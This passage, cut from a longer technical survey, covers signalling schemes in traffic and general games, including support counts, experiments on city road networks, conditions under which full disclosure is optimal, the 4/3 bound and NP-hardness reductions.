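cells, within each of which the order is fixed. For fixed M, this number grows like n^(2(M−1)). Multiplying by the number of support profiles for one order gives a bound that grows like n^(2(M−1)+r), where each extra state adds two to the exponent and each extra population adds one. The factor that depends only on r grows doubly exponentially.

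| Populations | States | Bound for 20 links | All support profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,820 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 3 | 362,920 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 4 | 22,866,520 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 2 | 687,600 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 2 | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

With four states, the bound for 20 links exceeds the total number of sets, but it becomes useful for larger networks. For 100 links, it is about 2 × 10¹², compared with about 10³⁰ sets.

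Part of the growth in r comes from overcounting. Ranking the populations by equilibrium cost, with ties allowed, determines the classes in which each is active. Three populations have only 13 such rankings, but the bound allows 15³ = 3,375 combinations of classes. For a fixed number of states and populations, an algorithm can list the supports and find the best scheme in polynomial time, but even with the smaller count, the power of n increases with both numbers.

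### Real road networks

Griesbach and colleagues ran the recursive search on standard models of actual cities because real networks are neither parallel links nor nested shortcuts. In the 2022 experiments with uncertain offsets, they sent a demand of 100,000 from junction 1 to junction 19 of the Sioux Falls network and ran 50 instances in each setting. They found "a low two-digit number" of supports.

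The study of uncertain demand used six networks. Travel times follow a US Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. Griesbach and colleagues replaced the fourth-power term with a linear one to make travel times affine in traffic. For each network they drew 40 different origin-destination pairs at random. The high demand was the total number of trips in the original data, all sent between the chosen pair, and the low demand was one fifth of that.

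| Network | Junctions | Roads | Average number of supports | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 4.67 | 9 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 258 | 5.15 | 12 |
| Berlin-Friedrichshain | 224 | 523 | 5.28 | 12 |
| Berlin-Prenzlauer Berg | 352 | 749 | 4.90 | 11 |
| Berlin-Tiergarten | 361 | 766 | 5.10 | 11 |
| Berlin-Mitte | 398 | 871 | 5.15 | 11 |

The number of supports hardly changed as the networks grew from 76 roads to 871. When the low demand was four fifths of the high demand, the largest number of supports fell to between three and five. We should expect this drop, since the supports are those that occur between the two demands, and a narrower range contains fewer changes of support.

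With a prior of 1/2, full disclosure was optimal in every instance on five of the networks and in 98 per cent of those on Berlin-Friedrichshain. In one Friedrichshain instance, the best scheme always sent the same signal when demand was low and randomised between two when it was high. Its gain over full disclosure was too small to change the network's average to four decimal places. Costs were 0.4 to 0.6 per cent higher with no disclosure than under the best scheme, and 0.9 to 1.4 per cent higher under the best scheme than under a planner's assignment of routes.

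These experiments support the view that the list is short in practice, but they cover only one population and two states. A real city has drivers travelling between many pairs of places at once, and sending all its traffic between two points may change how many routes drivers use. The search also relied on approximate equilibria, so it could have missed a support that occurs only in a very narrow range of beliefs.

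### Long lists and fast algorithms

Any algorithm that lists all the supports needs exponential time on the nested Braess networks, because there are exponentially many supports. This does not prove that finding the best scheme takes exponential time, since an algorithm might find it without listing them all.

In the two-level example, the cost per driver is 6.9 at m = 0 and 136 at m = 1, and the cost curve lies above the straight line joining these points at every belief between them. Full disclosure is therefore optimal for every prior. With a prior of 1/2, the expected cost per driver is about 71.5 under full disclosure and 102.3 under no disclosure. The optimal scheme uses only two of the eight supports, and two equilibrium computations are enough to find its cost.

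The cost in such a network also never falls as m rises, because a higher m only makes the direct road worse and pushes drivers into the nested network. The FPTAS for two possible demands therefore works here too.

Other optimisation problems also combine a long list of solutions with a fast algorithm. The minimum cut problem is to find the set of links with the least total weight whose removal separates two points of a network. Suppose each link's weight changes linearly with a parameter. According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), Mulmuley constructed networks in which the minimum cut changes superpolynomially often over an interval of the parameter, although the problem can be solved quickly at any single value. The weight of the minimum cut is a minimum of linear functions and hence concave, so we can still find its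 highest value quickly by repeatedly narrowing the interval.

For two states and uncertain offsets on an arbitrary network, the cost can rise and fall many times, and neither concavity nor monotonicity is available. But it cannot change too steeply. Send one unit of electric current from s to t through the active roads, treating each slope a_e as a resistance, and let f_e be the current on road e. Multiply the equation a_e x_e + b̄_e = π_w − π_v by f_e and add up over the active roads. The right-hand side becomes π_t, because f carries one unit from s to t. On the left, the sum of a_e f_e x_e is the demand times the voltage between s and t, which does not depend on the belief. Within one region, therefore,

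π_t = constant + Σ_e f_e b̄_e.

Each road carries at most one unit of traffic, so the slope of the cost per driver with respect to m is at most L in absolute value, where L is the sum over all roads of the difference between the offsets in the two states. In the three-link network, L is 4 + 5 = 9, and the steepest part of the curve has slope −5.

We can therefore approximate the best scheme by computing the equilibrium cost at evenly spaced beliefs 0, δ, 2δ, …, 1 and choosing the best scheme that uses only these beliefs. Any other belief is a weighted average of its two neighbours on the grid, and replacing it with those neighbours raises the expected cost by at most Lδ/2. For example, if the offsets differ by 30 minutes in total, 16 evenly spaced beliefs are enough to come within one minute per driver of the best scheme. This calculation does not depend on the number of supports.

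The guarantee is weaker than that of an FPTAS because it limits the error in minutes rather than as a proportion of the lowest travel time, and because the number of beliefs in the grid grows in proportion to L. A road whose closure adds a very large offset therefore makes the grid very large. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method does not contradict the hardness result of Bhaskar and colleagues, which allows any number of states.

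The main result on two states since 2022 is the FPTAS for two possible demands. For two states with uncertain offsets on general networks, there seems to be no known polynomial-time algorithm for the exact optimum and no proof that none exists. The recursive search solves the cases in which few supports occur, and the nested Braess networks show only that this method can fail.

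## When revealing everything is best, and why 4/3 cannot be beaten in general

Full disclosure is always optimal on parallel links with a single population, and on a larger class of networks, so in these cases the principal has no supports to choose. Outside that class, the best scheme may hide information, and finding even a moderately good scheme can be NP-hard.

### The lowest cost among all supports

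In 2022, Griesbach and colleagues proved that full disclosure is optimal on every series-parallel network with one origin, one destination, affine costs and uncertain offsets. Series-parallel networks are those we can build from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

The proof compares the equilibrium with supports that drivers do not use. For any set A of roads that reaches every junction, the equations for active roads have exactly one solution at every belief, including beliefs at which A is not the equilibrium support. Let C_A(μ) be the cost in that solution. It is affine over the whole space of beliefs, but outside the belief region of A the solution may contain negative flows or leave a cheaper road empty. On any network, the equilibrium cost C(μ) equals C_A(μ) for the support A that occurs at μ. On a series-parallel network, it is also the smallest of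 these numbers:

C(μ) = min_A C_A(μ).

The three-link network illustrates the formula. The cost would be 2 + 4m with the lower link alone, 7 − 5m with the upper link alone, 3.5 − m/2 with the two together, and 3 with any set that contains the middle link. At each m, the smallest of these four numbers is the equilibrium cost we found earlier.

The formula holds because, for a given amount of traffic, no set A gives a lower cost than the equilibrium. Equivalently, at a given travel cost p, the equations for A never give more traffic than the equilibrium carries. We prove this by building up the network step by step.

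- On a single road with cost a·x + b, the equations give a flow of (p − b)/a. The equilibrium flow is the same, or zero if this number is negative.
- When two networks lie side by side, each carries its own traffic at the same cost p. If A carries no more than the equilibrium in either part, it carries no more in total.
- When two networks lie end to end, the same traffic passes through both and the costs add up. If A is no cheaper than the equilibrium in either part, it is no cheaper in total.

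Griesbach and colleagues use the same two ways of joining networks, but they improve one support at a time. Whenever the solution for A is not an equilibrium, they find another support with a lower cost, or with the same cost and fewer roads.

A minimum of affine functions is concave, so the equilibrium cost at a belief is at least the average of the costs in the individual states, weighted by the belief. The principal can therefore replace every signal with an announcement of the true state, which is full disclosure, without raising the expected cost.

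The argument also covers uncertain demand. C_A is jointly affine in the amount of traffic and the offsets. With uncertain demand, the equations contain S units of traffic and offsets of b_e·D. Both S and D are linear in the belief, so C_A is again affine in the belief, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Griesbach and colleagues proved this version in their paper on unknown demand.

The argument fails when slopes are uncertain, even on two parallel links. Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games*, consider two roads, one with a travel time equal to its flow and the other with a constant travel time of 1. Drivers do not know which is which. If they assign probability q to a given road being the one that congests, a share q of them takes that road, and the expected cost is q² − q + 1. This cost is lowest, at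 0.75, when q = 1/2. With a prior of 1/2, every signal that changes beliefs therefore raises the cost, and full disclosure raises it to 1.

### The shortcut that drivers should fear

The formula min_A C_A(μ) implies that closing a road never lowers the equilibrium cost, because a closure only removes possible supports. In networks with Braess's paradox, however, closing a road can lower the cost, and Griesbach and colleagues use such a network to show that full disclosure is not always optimal.

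One unit of traffic travels from s to t through junction v or junction w. The roads s→v and w→t each take time x, where x is the amount of traffic on that road, and the roads v→t and s→w each take time 1. A shortcut from v to w takes time 0 in state 1 and time 1 in state 2. Let m be the probability of state 2. If drivers ignore the shortcut, half of them take each outer route, and each trip takes time 3/2. If drivers use all five roads, the expected time per trip is 2 − m.

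For m below 1/2, drivers use the shortcut and the cost is 2 − m, although leaving it empty would lower the cost to 3/2. For larger m, the shortcut is empty and the cost is 3/2. The equilibrium cost is the larger of 2 − m and 3/2, which is convex in m. When the states are equally likely, the cost is 7/4 under full disclosure and 3/2 when nothing is revealed.

We can widen the gap by making the delay on the shortcut longer and rarer. Suppose the delay is K in state 2, which has probability 1/(2K). Without further information, drivers expect a delay of 1/2, so the route through the shortcut takes at least 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. Nobody gains by taking it, and everyone's travel time is 3/2. Under full disclosure, drivers know on most days that the shortcut is clear, and they all take it, which gives a travel time of 2. For K = 10, the shortcut is slow one day in twenty, and the average travel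 time under full disclosure is 1.975. As K grows, the ratio of this average to the travel time without information approaches 4/3.

Silence works here because a small chance of a long delay deters drivers from the shortcut. Since nobody takes it, nobody suffers the delay.

Every network that is not series-parallel can contain a case like this. Griesbach and colleagues prove it with a criterion due to Duffin, which ignores the direction of the roads. A network fails to be series-parallel exactly when two routes from origin to destination cross some road b in opposite directions. These two routes contain a Braess network with b as its shortcut. We can then choose costs that recreate the example:

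- two of the outer roads cost x and the other two cost 1;
- b costs 0 in one state and 1 in the other;
- the remaining roads on the two routes cost nothing;
- all other roads in the network are too expensive to use.

The theorem implies that for any network that is not series-parallel, some choice of costs makes full disclosure suboptimal. Full disclosure may still be best for the roads' actual costs, and it was optimal on almost all of the city networks in the previous section, which are not series-parallel.

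### Two populations on two links

The theorem also needs a single population. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two parallel links and two populations, each of size 1/2. Population 1, which might consist of lorries, can use only link 1, while population 2 can use either link.

| | Link 1 | Link 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x | 1 |
| State 2 | x + 1 | 1/2 |

Under full disclosure, everyone takes link 1 in state 1, at a cost of 1. In state 2, population 1 has a cost of 3/2 on link 1 and population 2 has a cost of 1/2 on link 2, so the average cost is again 1. If the states are equally likely and the principal reveals nothing, drivers expect link 1 to cost x + 1/2 and link 2 to cost 3/4. Population 1 then takes link 1 at an expected cost of 1, population 2 takes link 2 at an expected cost of 3/4, and the average falls to 7/8.

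Full disclosure does harm in state 1. Population 2 learns that link 1 is clear and moves there. Its members gain nothing in equilibrium, because both links then cost 1, but the move doubles the traffic on link 1, and population 1 has no other link to use.

No partial disclosure improves on silence in this example. As the probability m of state 2 rises from 0 to 1, the average cost falls from 1 to 5/6 as 1 − m/2 until m = 1/3, then rises back to 1 as 3/4 + m/4. This curve is convex, so splitting the prior cannot lower the cost.

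### Full disclosure is never worse than 4/3

Full disclosure can be suboptimal, but Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with affine costs its total cost is at most 4/3 that of the best scheme. They compare both costs with the cost when a planner who knows the state assigns every driver a route.

Whatever signals the principal sends, the resulting traffic flow in each state costs at least as much as the planner's. The expected cost of any scheme is therefore at least the planner's. Under full disclosure, drivers in each state reach the equilibrium of a network with known costs. The largest possible ratio of such an equilibrium's cost to the cost of the planner's flow is called the price of anarchy, and it is 4/3 for affine costs.

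A short calculation gives this number. Let x be the equilibrium flow and y the planner's flow. In equilibrium, every driver takes a cheapest route at the current travel times a_e x_e + b_e. At those same travel times, the routes in y therefore cost at least as much in total:

Σ (a_e x_e + b_e) x_e ≤ Σ (a_e x_e + b_e) y_e = Σ (a_e y_e + b_e) y_e + Σ a_e y_e (x_e − y_e).

The product y_e (x_e − y_e) is at most x_e²/4, so the last sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Subtracting that quarter from both sides shows that three quarters of the equilibrium cost is at most the planner's cost.

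This guarantee holds for several populations and for slopes that depend on the state. It also covers private signals, because private advice cannot do better than the planner, though it can match the planner in the two-road example of Ambrogio and colleagues. No guarantee below 4/3 is possible for full disclosure, since the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 4/3 in the example of the shortcut with a rare delay and equals it in the two-road example of Ferguson and colleagues.

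An algorithm that examines the network might still find better signals than full disclosure, but Bhaskar and colleagues show that guaranteeing a cost within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the lowest is NP-hard for any ε > 0, even with one population. Their proof relies on an earlier result about road tolls.

### Tolls that nobody pays

The effect of a toll depends on whether we count the money as a cost. Ferguson and colleagues count only travel time. They let the operator set new tolls after each signal so that the drivers' equilibrium is the flow that minimizes expected travel time under their current belief. For a fixed flow, expected travel time is linear in the belief, so the expected travel time of the best flow is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. This means that more information never raises expected travel time.

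Signals and tolls together can also lower average travel time when neither does so alone. In another of their examples, the travel time is x + 1 on the first road and either x or x + 2, with equal probability, on the second. The average travel time is 1.5 without intervention, and neither signals nor a fixed toll alone can lower it. Full disclosure combined with a fixed toll of 0.5 on the first road lowers it to 1.4375.

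Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, consider tolls that are not returned to drivers, so the cost is travel time plus tolls. A toll can still help if it keeps drivers off a road, because then nobody pays it. In the Braess network with a delay-free shortcut, a toll of 1/2 on the shortcut lowers the cost from 2 to 3/2. The standard economic recommendation is to charge each driver for the delay they cause others, which would put a toll of 1/2 on each of the two roads with cost x. Drivers would spread over the outer routes as before, but everyone would pay 1/2, so the cost would be 2 again.

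Cole and colleagues prove that with affine costs, tolls can never do better than closing some roads. Finding the best tolls therefore amounts to deciding which roads to close, and this is hard even to approximate.

The lecture slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020) show why. They start from a network of one-way roads with two pairs of junctions, s₁ and t₁, and s₂ and t₂. Deciding whether there is a route from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ that do not meet is NP-complete. We add an origin s and a destination t, make all the old roads free, and give the new roads these costs:

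| New road | Cost |
|---|---|
| s→s₁ | 1 |
| t₁→t | x |
| s→s₂ | x |
| t₂→t | 1 |

If the two separate routes exist, we close all other old roads. Half of the traffic takes each route, and everyone pays 3/2.

Suppose the two separate routes do not exist. If the open roads connect both pairs, the two routes meet at some junction, where drivers from s₂ can cross over to t₁. All traffic then takes both of the roads with cost x, and each driver has a total cost of 2. If the open roads connect only one pair, everyone takes that pair's route and has a cost of 1 on each of its two new roads, which again totals 2. Closing roads therefore cannot bring the cost below 2.

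The best closure thus costs either 3/2 or at least 2, depending on the answer to the NP-complete question. An algorithm that always found a closure costing less than 4/3 times the best would distinguish the two cases.

### Turning beliefs into tolls

The expected delay on the shortcut acts like a toll that keeps all drivers off the road. If road e has a delay of K with probability μ_e, drivers expect an extra delay of K·μ_e there. Bhaskar and colleagues use this to translate the toll problem into a signalling problem.

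Take a network G with m roads, affine travel times and one unit of traffic. Let L be its equilibrium travel time without tolls and L* its equilibrium travel time with the best set of roads closed. The construction makes two copies of G. A new origin has an entry road to each copy, and an exit road leads from each copy to a new destination. These entry and exit roads normally have zero travel time. There is one state for each copied road and one for each entry road, so there are 2m + 2 states. In each state, the corresponding road's travel time increases by 8m³L and the other roads are unchanged. Each copied road's state has a prior probability of 1/m². The two entry roads' states share the remaining probability of 1 − 2/m equally.

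Now suppose we know which roads to close in G. The principal uses two signals with probability 1/2 each. After the first signal, drivers should use copy 1 with those roads closed, so the signal leaves them with the following beliefs:

- The entry road to copy 2 has probability 1 − 2/m of being slow. Its expected delay is enormous, and everyone uses copy 1.
- Each road in copy 1 that should be closed has probability 2/m². This adds an expected delay of 16mL, which keeps everyone off it.
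- Each road in copy 1 that should stay open has probability 0.
- Each road in copy 2 whose counterpart stays open has probability 2/m². This has no effect, because nobody enters copy 2.

The second signal does the same with the copies exchanged. The two beliefs average to the prior, and the expected cost is L*.

The second copy is needed because beliefs must average to the prior. Each road that should stay open has some probability of being slow, and the principal must reveal this possibility after some signal. With two copies, the principal can reveal it when nobody is using the copy that contains the road.

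For example, let G be the Braess network with a free shortcut, so that m = 5, L = 2 and L* = 3/2. The added delay is 8 × 125 × 2 = 2,000. Each copied road is slow with prior probability 0.04, and each entry road with prior probability 0.3. After the first signal, drivers expect an extra delay of 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200 at the entry to copy 2 and 0.08 × 2,000 = 160 on the shortcut in copy 1, so they take the outer routes in copy 1 and have a travel time of 3/2. Under full disclosure, the expected travel time would be about 1.67, because drivers who know that one entry is slow all take the open shortcut in the other copy.

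The proof must also turn any good signalling scheme into good tolls. Suppose a scheme has expected cost L′. We can assume L′ is at most L, since otherwise charging no tolls would suffice. The copied roads together have a prior probability of only 2/m of being slow, so drivers rarely receive a signal that makes them almost certain that a copied road is slow. With probability at least 1 − 4/m, they receive a signal after which they give the two entry roads a combined probability of at least 1/m of being slow. At least one such signal leads to a cost of no more than L′/(1 − 4/m).

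After that signal, one of the entries has probability at least 1/(2m) and hence expected delay at least 4m²L, so nobody uses it. All traffic goes through the other copy, where road e has an extra expected cost of 8m³L·μ_e. We charge this amount as a toll on the corresponding road of G. Drivers in G then face the same costs as drivers in the copy, so they reach the same equilibrium, and their cost is at most L′/(1 − 4/m).

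An algorithm that always found signals within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the best would find tolls within a factor of (4/3 − ε)/(1 − 4/m) of the best. When ε = 0.1, this factor is below 1.284 for networks with at least 103 roads, and we can solve smaller networks by trying every set of closures. The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

In this construction, choosing beliefs means choosing which roads to close, and this remains hard even for an algorithm that never lists a support.

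### What changes when there are few states

Griesbach and colleagues point out two strong assumptions in the reduction. The network can have any structure, however unlike a real road network, and the number of states grows with the number of roads. For a network with 76 roads, like Sioux Falls, there would be 154 states, and each copied road would be slow with probability 1 in 5,776. If the normal trip took 30 minutes, the delay would be about 200 years.

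The reduction does not work when the number of states M is fixed. After any signal, the expected offsets are a weighted average of M fixed lists of offsets, so the principal cannot impose an arbitrary pattern of tolls on a large network. Fast algorithms exist for some cases with few states, but the failure of the reduction does not prove that the problem is easy whenever M is fixed.

One is the FPTAS for two possible demands, which works on every network with one origin and one destination, including those on which choosing the best closures is NP-hard. The principal has much less control in this setting than in the reduction, because signals change only the demand that drivers expect and cannot single out a road. Griesbach and colleagues show that the number of sampled beliefs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network and to 1/ε, so halving the permitted error roughly doubles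 the number of equilibria to compute.

The limit on states also helps when traffic forms queues. Griesbach, Klimm and colleagues studied parallel links with uncertain offsets, such as the security lanes at an airport, in *Optimizing Throughput and Makespan of Queuing Systems by Information Design* (2024). People arrive at a constant rate, and each link has a fixed capacity. A queue forms when people arrive at a link faster than it can serve them. Newcomers choose the link with the shortest expected total time.

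The best signals depend on the principal's goal. If the goal is for the last person to leave as early as possible, full disclosure is always optimal. Griesbach and colleagues prove that the last departure is never earlier when people act on wrong offsets than when they act on the true ones. If the goal is to get as many people as possible through by a deadline, full disclosure is not always optimal.

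In their example, one person arrives per minute on average and the deadline is minute 5. Lane 1 can serve 1/3 of a person per minute and lane 2 can serve 2/3. After queuing, a person needs the following number of minutes:

| | Lane 1 | Lane 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 4 |
| State 2 | 5 | 3 |

If people know the state is 1, they all queue at lane 1 for the first minute and a half. Those who then turn to lane 2 come out after the deadline, so only 4/3 people get through on average. In state 2, people start with lane 2, and again 4/3 get through. If people instead believe that state 2 has probability 3/5, both lanes have the same expected time and people use both from the start. Then 2 get through in state 1 and 4/3 in state 2, an average of 1.6.

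When the two states are equally likely, the best scheme leads to a belief of either 0 or 3/5 that the state is 2. In state 2 the principal always sends the signal that leads to the 3/5 belief, and in state 1 the principal sends it two thirds of the time. On average 1.56 people get through, compared with 1.5 if the principal reveals nothing and 1.33 if the principal reveals everything.

Finding the best scheme is harder here than with affine travel costs, because the expected number who get through is quadratic in the belief within each region, and the best beliefs can be irrational. It is quadratic because the number who get through in each state is affine in the belief within a region, and the expectation multiplies that number by the state's probability. Griesbach and colleagues give an FPTAS that rounds this probability down to a power of 1 − ε. The rounded function is affine inside each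 cell of a finer subdivision and never exceeds the true one, so it is enough to consider beliefs at the corners of the cells, and a linear program finds the best among them.

They also give an algorithm that approximates the best value within any fixed additive error, though it does not produce the signals that achieve it. Both algorithms run in polynomial time only if the number of states is fixed. For 20 links and two states, 610 dividing lines separate the cells, not counting those from the rounding. With four states there are 1,030 dividing planes. A corner is a point where three of them meet, so there can be about 180 million corners.

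## General games with public signals

In traffic games with known slopes, a change of belief affects only the offsets, so a linear program can find the best signals for given supports. In an ordinary payoff table, a change of belief can alter every entry, and this linear program no longer works. The game may also have several equilibria.

### A support profile for each signal

Suppose two players face one of M states, and each state has its own payoff table. After a public signal that leaves both players with the belief μ, they play the game given by the average of the M tables, weighted by μ. Once we fix a rule for choosing among equilibria, the earlier proof that M signals are enough applies here, because it works for any payoff function f(μ). The principal therefore needs at most M beliefs, each with its own support profile.

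With five strategies per player there are 31 × 31 = 961 support pairs, and with three states there are C(961, 3) = 147,455,840 ways to choose three different pairs. That count is slightly too small, because the best scheme may need the same support pair for more than one signal. In road networks we could merge two signals with the same support without making the scheme worse, but in games given by payoff tables this can fail.

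The 2 by 2 game of the first section shows why. Column pays Row a for Up and Left, 0 for Up and Right, 1 for Down and Left, and 2 for Down and Right, where a is now 2 or 3 with equal probability. Let m be the players' expected value of a. Since m is always above 1, both players mix, Column plays Left with probability 2/(m + 1), and Row earns 2m/(m + 1). Every belief therefore leads to the same support pair. If the players know a, Row earns 4/3 or 3/2, about 1.417 on average, but if they only know that its expected value is 2.5, Row earns 10/7, about 1.429. Row's payoff is strictly concave in the belief, so a principal who wants Column to pay as little as possible must reveal the state, and both signals then lead to the same support pair.

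With S support profiles, there are C(S + M − 1, M) collections of M profiles, allowing repeats. In the example this is C(963, 3) = 148,379,361. With ten strategies per player it is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷.

### Products of beliefs and strategies

Write a_ij^θ for Row's payoff in state θ when Row plays i and Column plays j. If a signal is to produce the supports I and J, Column's probabilities y_j must satisfy

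Σ_j Σ_θ μ_θ a_ij^θ y_j = u for each i in I,

and the same sum must be at most u for every other i. Column's conditions look the same, with Row's probabilities x_i. When the belief is known, these conditions are linear in y. When the principal is also choosing the belief, they contain products μ_θ y_j of two unknowns. Such conditions are called bilinear, because they are linear in each set of unknowns when the other set is fixed.

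Multiplying by the probability of the signal removed the products from the traffic program, but here each term would still be a joint probability times y_j. We could treat each product μ_θ y_j as a single unknown z_θj. The program would then need a nonlinear constraint to ensure that the numbers z_θj are products of a belief and a strategy. Without this constraint, the program could return a solution in which Column's choice depends on the state, although Column knows only the signal.

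### A region with a curved edge

A small zero-sum game shows what bilinear conditions do to belief regions. Column's lost cargo, worth 16, lies at site 1, at site 2 or at neither, and the players assign these states the probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃. Row can search one site, and finds the cargo if it is there and Column is not guarding that site. Row can also accept a payment of 3 from Column and go home. Column can guard only one site. The expected payments to Row are:

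| | Guard site 1 | Guard site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Search site 1** | 0 | 16m₁ |
| **Search site 2** | 16m₂ | 0 |
| **Settle** | 3 | 3 |

If Column guards site 1 with probability g, searching site 1 earns Row 16m₁(1 − g) and searching site 2 earns 16m₂g. Column holds Row's gain from searching to its minimum by making these equal, which requires g = m₁/(m₁ + m₂). Row then expects 16m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) from searching, and settles if this is less than 3. The boundary between settling and searching is the curve

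16m₁m₂ = 3(m₁ + m₂),

which is part of a hyperbola. For example, the beliefs (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) both lie on the curve, so Row is willing to settle at either. Halfway between them, at (5/16, 9/16, 1/8), searching is worth 45/14, about 3.21, and Row searches.

If the cargo is certainly at one of the two sites and m is the probability of site 1, searching is worth 16m(1 − m). This is at least 3 exactly when m lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Row therefore settles at low m, searches in the middle and settles again at high m. In the traffic games with two states, by contrast, once drivers abandoned a support as m rose, they never used it again at a higher m.

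Now suppose the principal wants Row to earn as much as possible and the prior is m = 0.3. Revealing nothing gives Row 3.36, and revealing the state gives 3. To find the best scheme, we draw the straight line from the payoff of 3 at m = 0 that just touches the curve 16m(1 − m), which it does at m = √3/4, about 0.433. The best scheme uses the beliefs 0 and √3/4 and gives Row about 3.64. Since √3/4 is irrational and lies inside a region, as happened on roads with uncertain slopes, listing the corners of regions would not find it.

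### Which equilibrium the players choose

The cargo game is zero-sum, so the selection rule does not affect Row's payoff. In other games the rule can change which signals are best.

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to adopt a new standard, which they both believe is good with probability m. A firm that does not adopt earns 0. If both adopt, each earns 3 when the standard is good and −1 when it is bad. A firm that adopts alone earns 1 when the standard is good and −3 when it is bad. The expected payoff is therefore 4m − 1 from adopting together and 4m − 3 from adopting alone. For m between 1/4 and 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt and another in which neither does. The principal earns 1 if both adopt and 0 otherwise, and the prior probability that the standard is good is 0.3.

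| Scheme | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Reveal the state | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Beliefs of 0 and just above 3/4 | just below 0.4 | just below 0.4 |

Silence gives the principal the best possible payoff under optimistic selection, but it achieves nothing if the principal must expect the worst equilibrium, in which case the third scheme is best. In the prisoners' dilemma of the first section, a small change to the signals protected the principal against the worst equilibrium with little loss of payoff, but here the principal loses more than half the payoff. Mathevet and colleagues prove that an envelope still describes the best signals under various selection rules. The rule changes the principal's payoff function, and the principal still splits the prior to get the most from it.

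Optimistic selection makes the problem hard even without signals, because finding the best equilibrium of a single game is NP-hard. For this reason Dughmi studied signalling in zero-sum games, where a linear program finds the equilibrium payoff at any belief. Any remaining hardness must then come from the choice of beliefs.

### When the principal cares what the players do

Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but the strategies can differ. A principal who wants a player to choose a certain strategy therefore faces the selection problem again. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that for such a principal it is NP-hard to tell whether the best scheme is worth 0 or at least 1/2, even under optimistic selection, so there is no PTAS unless P = NP.

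Their proof starts from a network with an even number n of points, some of them joined by links. Deciding whether some n/2 points include at least one end of every link is NP-complete. In the corresponding game the state is a point, and all points are equally likely. Row chooses a point, and Column has three kinds of strategy:

| Column's choice | Column's payoff |
|---|---|
| a point | n/(n − 2) if it is neither the state nor Row's point, otherwise 0 |
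| a link | n/(n − 2) if the state is not one of its ends, otherwise 0 |
| "stop" | 1 |

Row loses whatever Column gains. The principal earns 1 if Column chooses "stop" and 0 otherwise.

Column will choose "stop" only if no point and no link has an expected payoff above 1. If the belief gives point v probability μ_v and Row chooses it with probability x_v, the condition for v is

(1 − x_v)(1 − μ_v) ≤ 1 − 2/n.

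Adding these inequalities over all n points gives n − 2 + Σ x_v μ_v ≤ n − 2. So Σ x_v μ_v must be zero, and every inequality must be an equality. For each point, one of x_v and μ_v is then 2/n and the other is 0, so the belief is spread evenly over exactly n/2 points. The condition for a link between u and v, μ_u + μ_v ≥ 2/n, requires at least one end to be among these n/2 points. Column can therefore choose "stop" only if those points touch every link.

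Conversely, if such a set exists, the principal can announce whether the state is in it. When it is, Row chooses uniformly among the other points and Column is willing to stop. This happens half the time, so the scheme has value at least 1/2.

The value can change abruptly when links are added. If four points are joined in a square, each pair of opposite corners touches all four links, so the principal can announce which pair contains the state, and Column always stops. If we add one diagonal, the pair at its ends still touches every link but the other pair does not, and the best value falls to 1/2. With both diagonals, no pair touches every link, and the value is 0.

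The proof works only for exact equilibria. Suppose the principal reveals nothing and Row chooses evenly among all n points. A link then earns Column exactly 1 on average, and a point earns (n − 1)²/(n(n − 2)), which is 1 + 1/(n(n − 2)). With 100 points, Column loses only about 0.0001 by stopping. If players ignore gains that small, revealing nothing earns the principal 1 in every such network, so no search is needed.

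### Small samples of strategies

An ε-equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Lipton and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a nearby ε-equilibrium with small supports and nearly the same payoffs.

Take a two-player game with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Draw k strategies at random from Column's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and let Column choose evenly from this sample. Each of Row's strategies now earns an average of k independent draws. By a standard bound on such averages, the chance that it earns at least ε/2 more than before is at most e^(−kε²/2). Row has n strategies that could go wrong in this way, so k must grow in proportion to ln n to keep the total chance of failure below one. After doing the same for Row and requiring the equilibrium payoffs to change by less than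 ε too, Lipton and colleagues arrive at samples of

k = 12 ln n / ε².

Since the chance of failure is below one, some pair of samples must work. An algorithm can find one by testing all C(n + k − 1, k)² pairs, which is quasi-polynomial in n. For an error of 0.1, k is smaller than n only in games with more than about 11,200 strategies per player, so the result matters for very large games.

The factor ln n comes from having to check every deviation. If we only want both players' payoffs to stay within ε of their equilibrium payoffs, even if someone might gain by deviating, samples of size 5/ε² are enough for any n. For m players, Lipton and colleagues need samples of size 3m² ln(m²n)/ε², which is logarithmic in n for a fixed number of players.

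### Fixing strategies instead of supports

The conditions for an equilibrium become linear in the belief once we fix the players' strategies, and small samples give us a finite list of strategies to fix. Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Signaling in Quasipolynomial Time*, use this to recover the linear program. For each strategy profile x on the list, the beliefs at which x is an ε-equilibrium satisfy

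Σ_θ μ_θ (payoff from x in state θ − payoff from deviating in state θ + ε) ≥ 0

for every player and every deviation. These inequalities describe a polytope.

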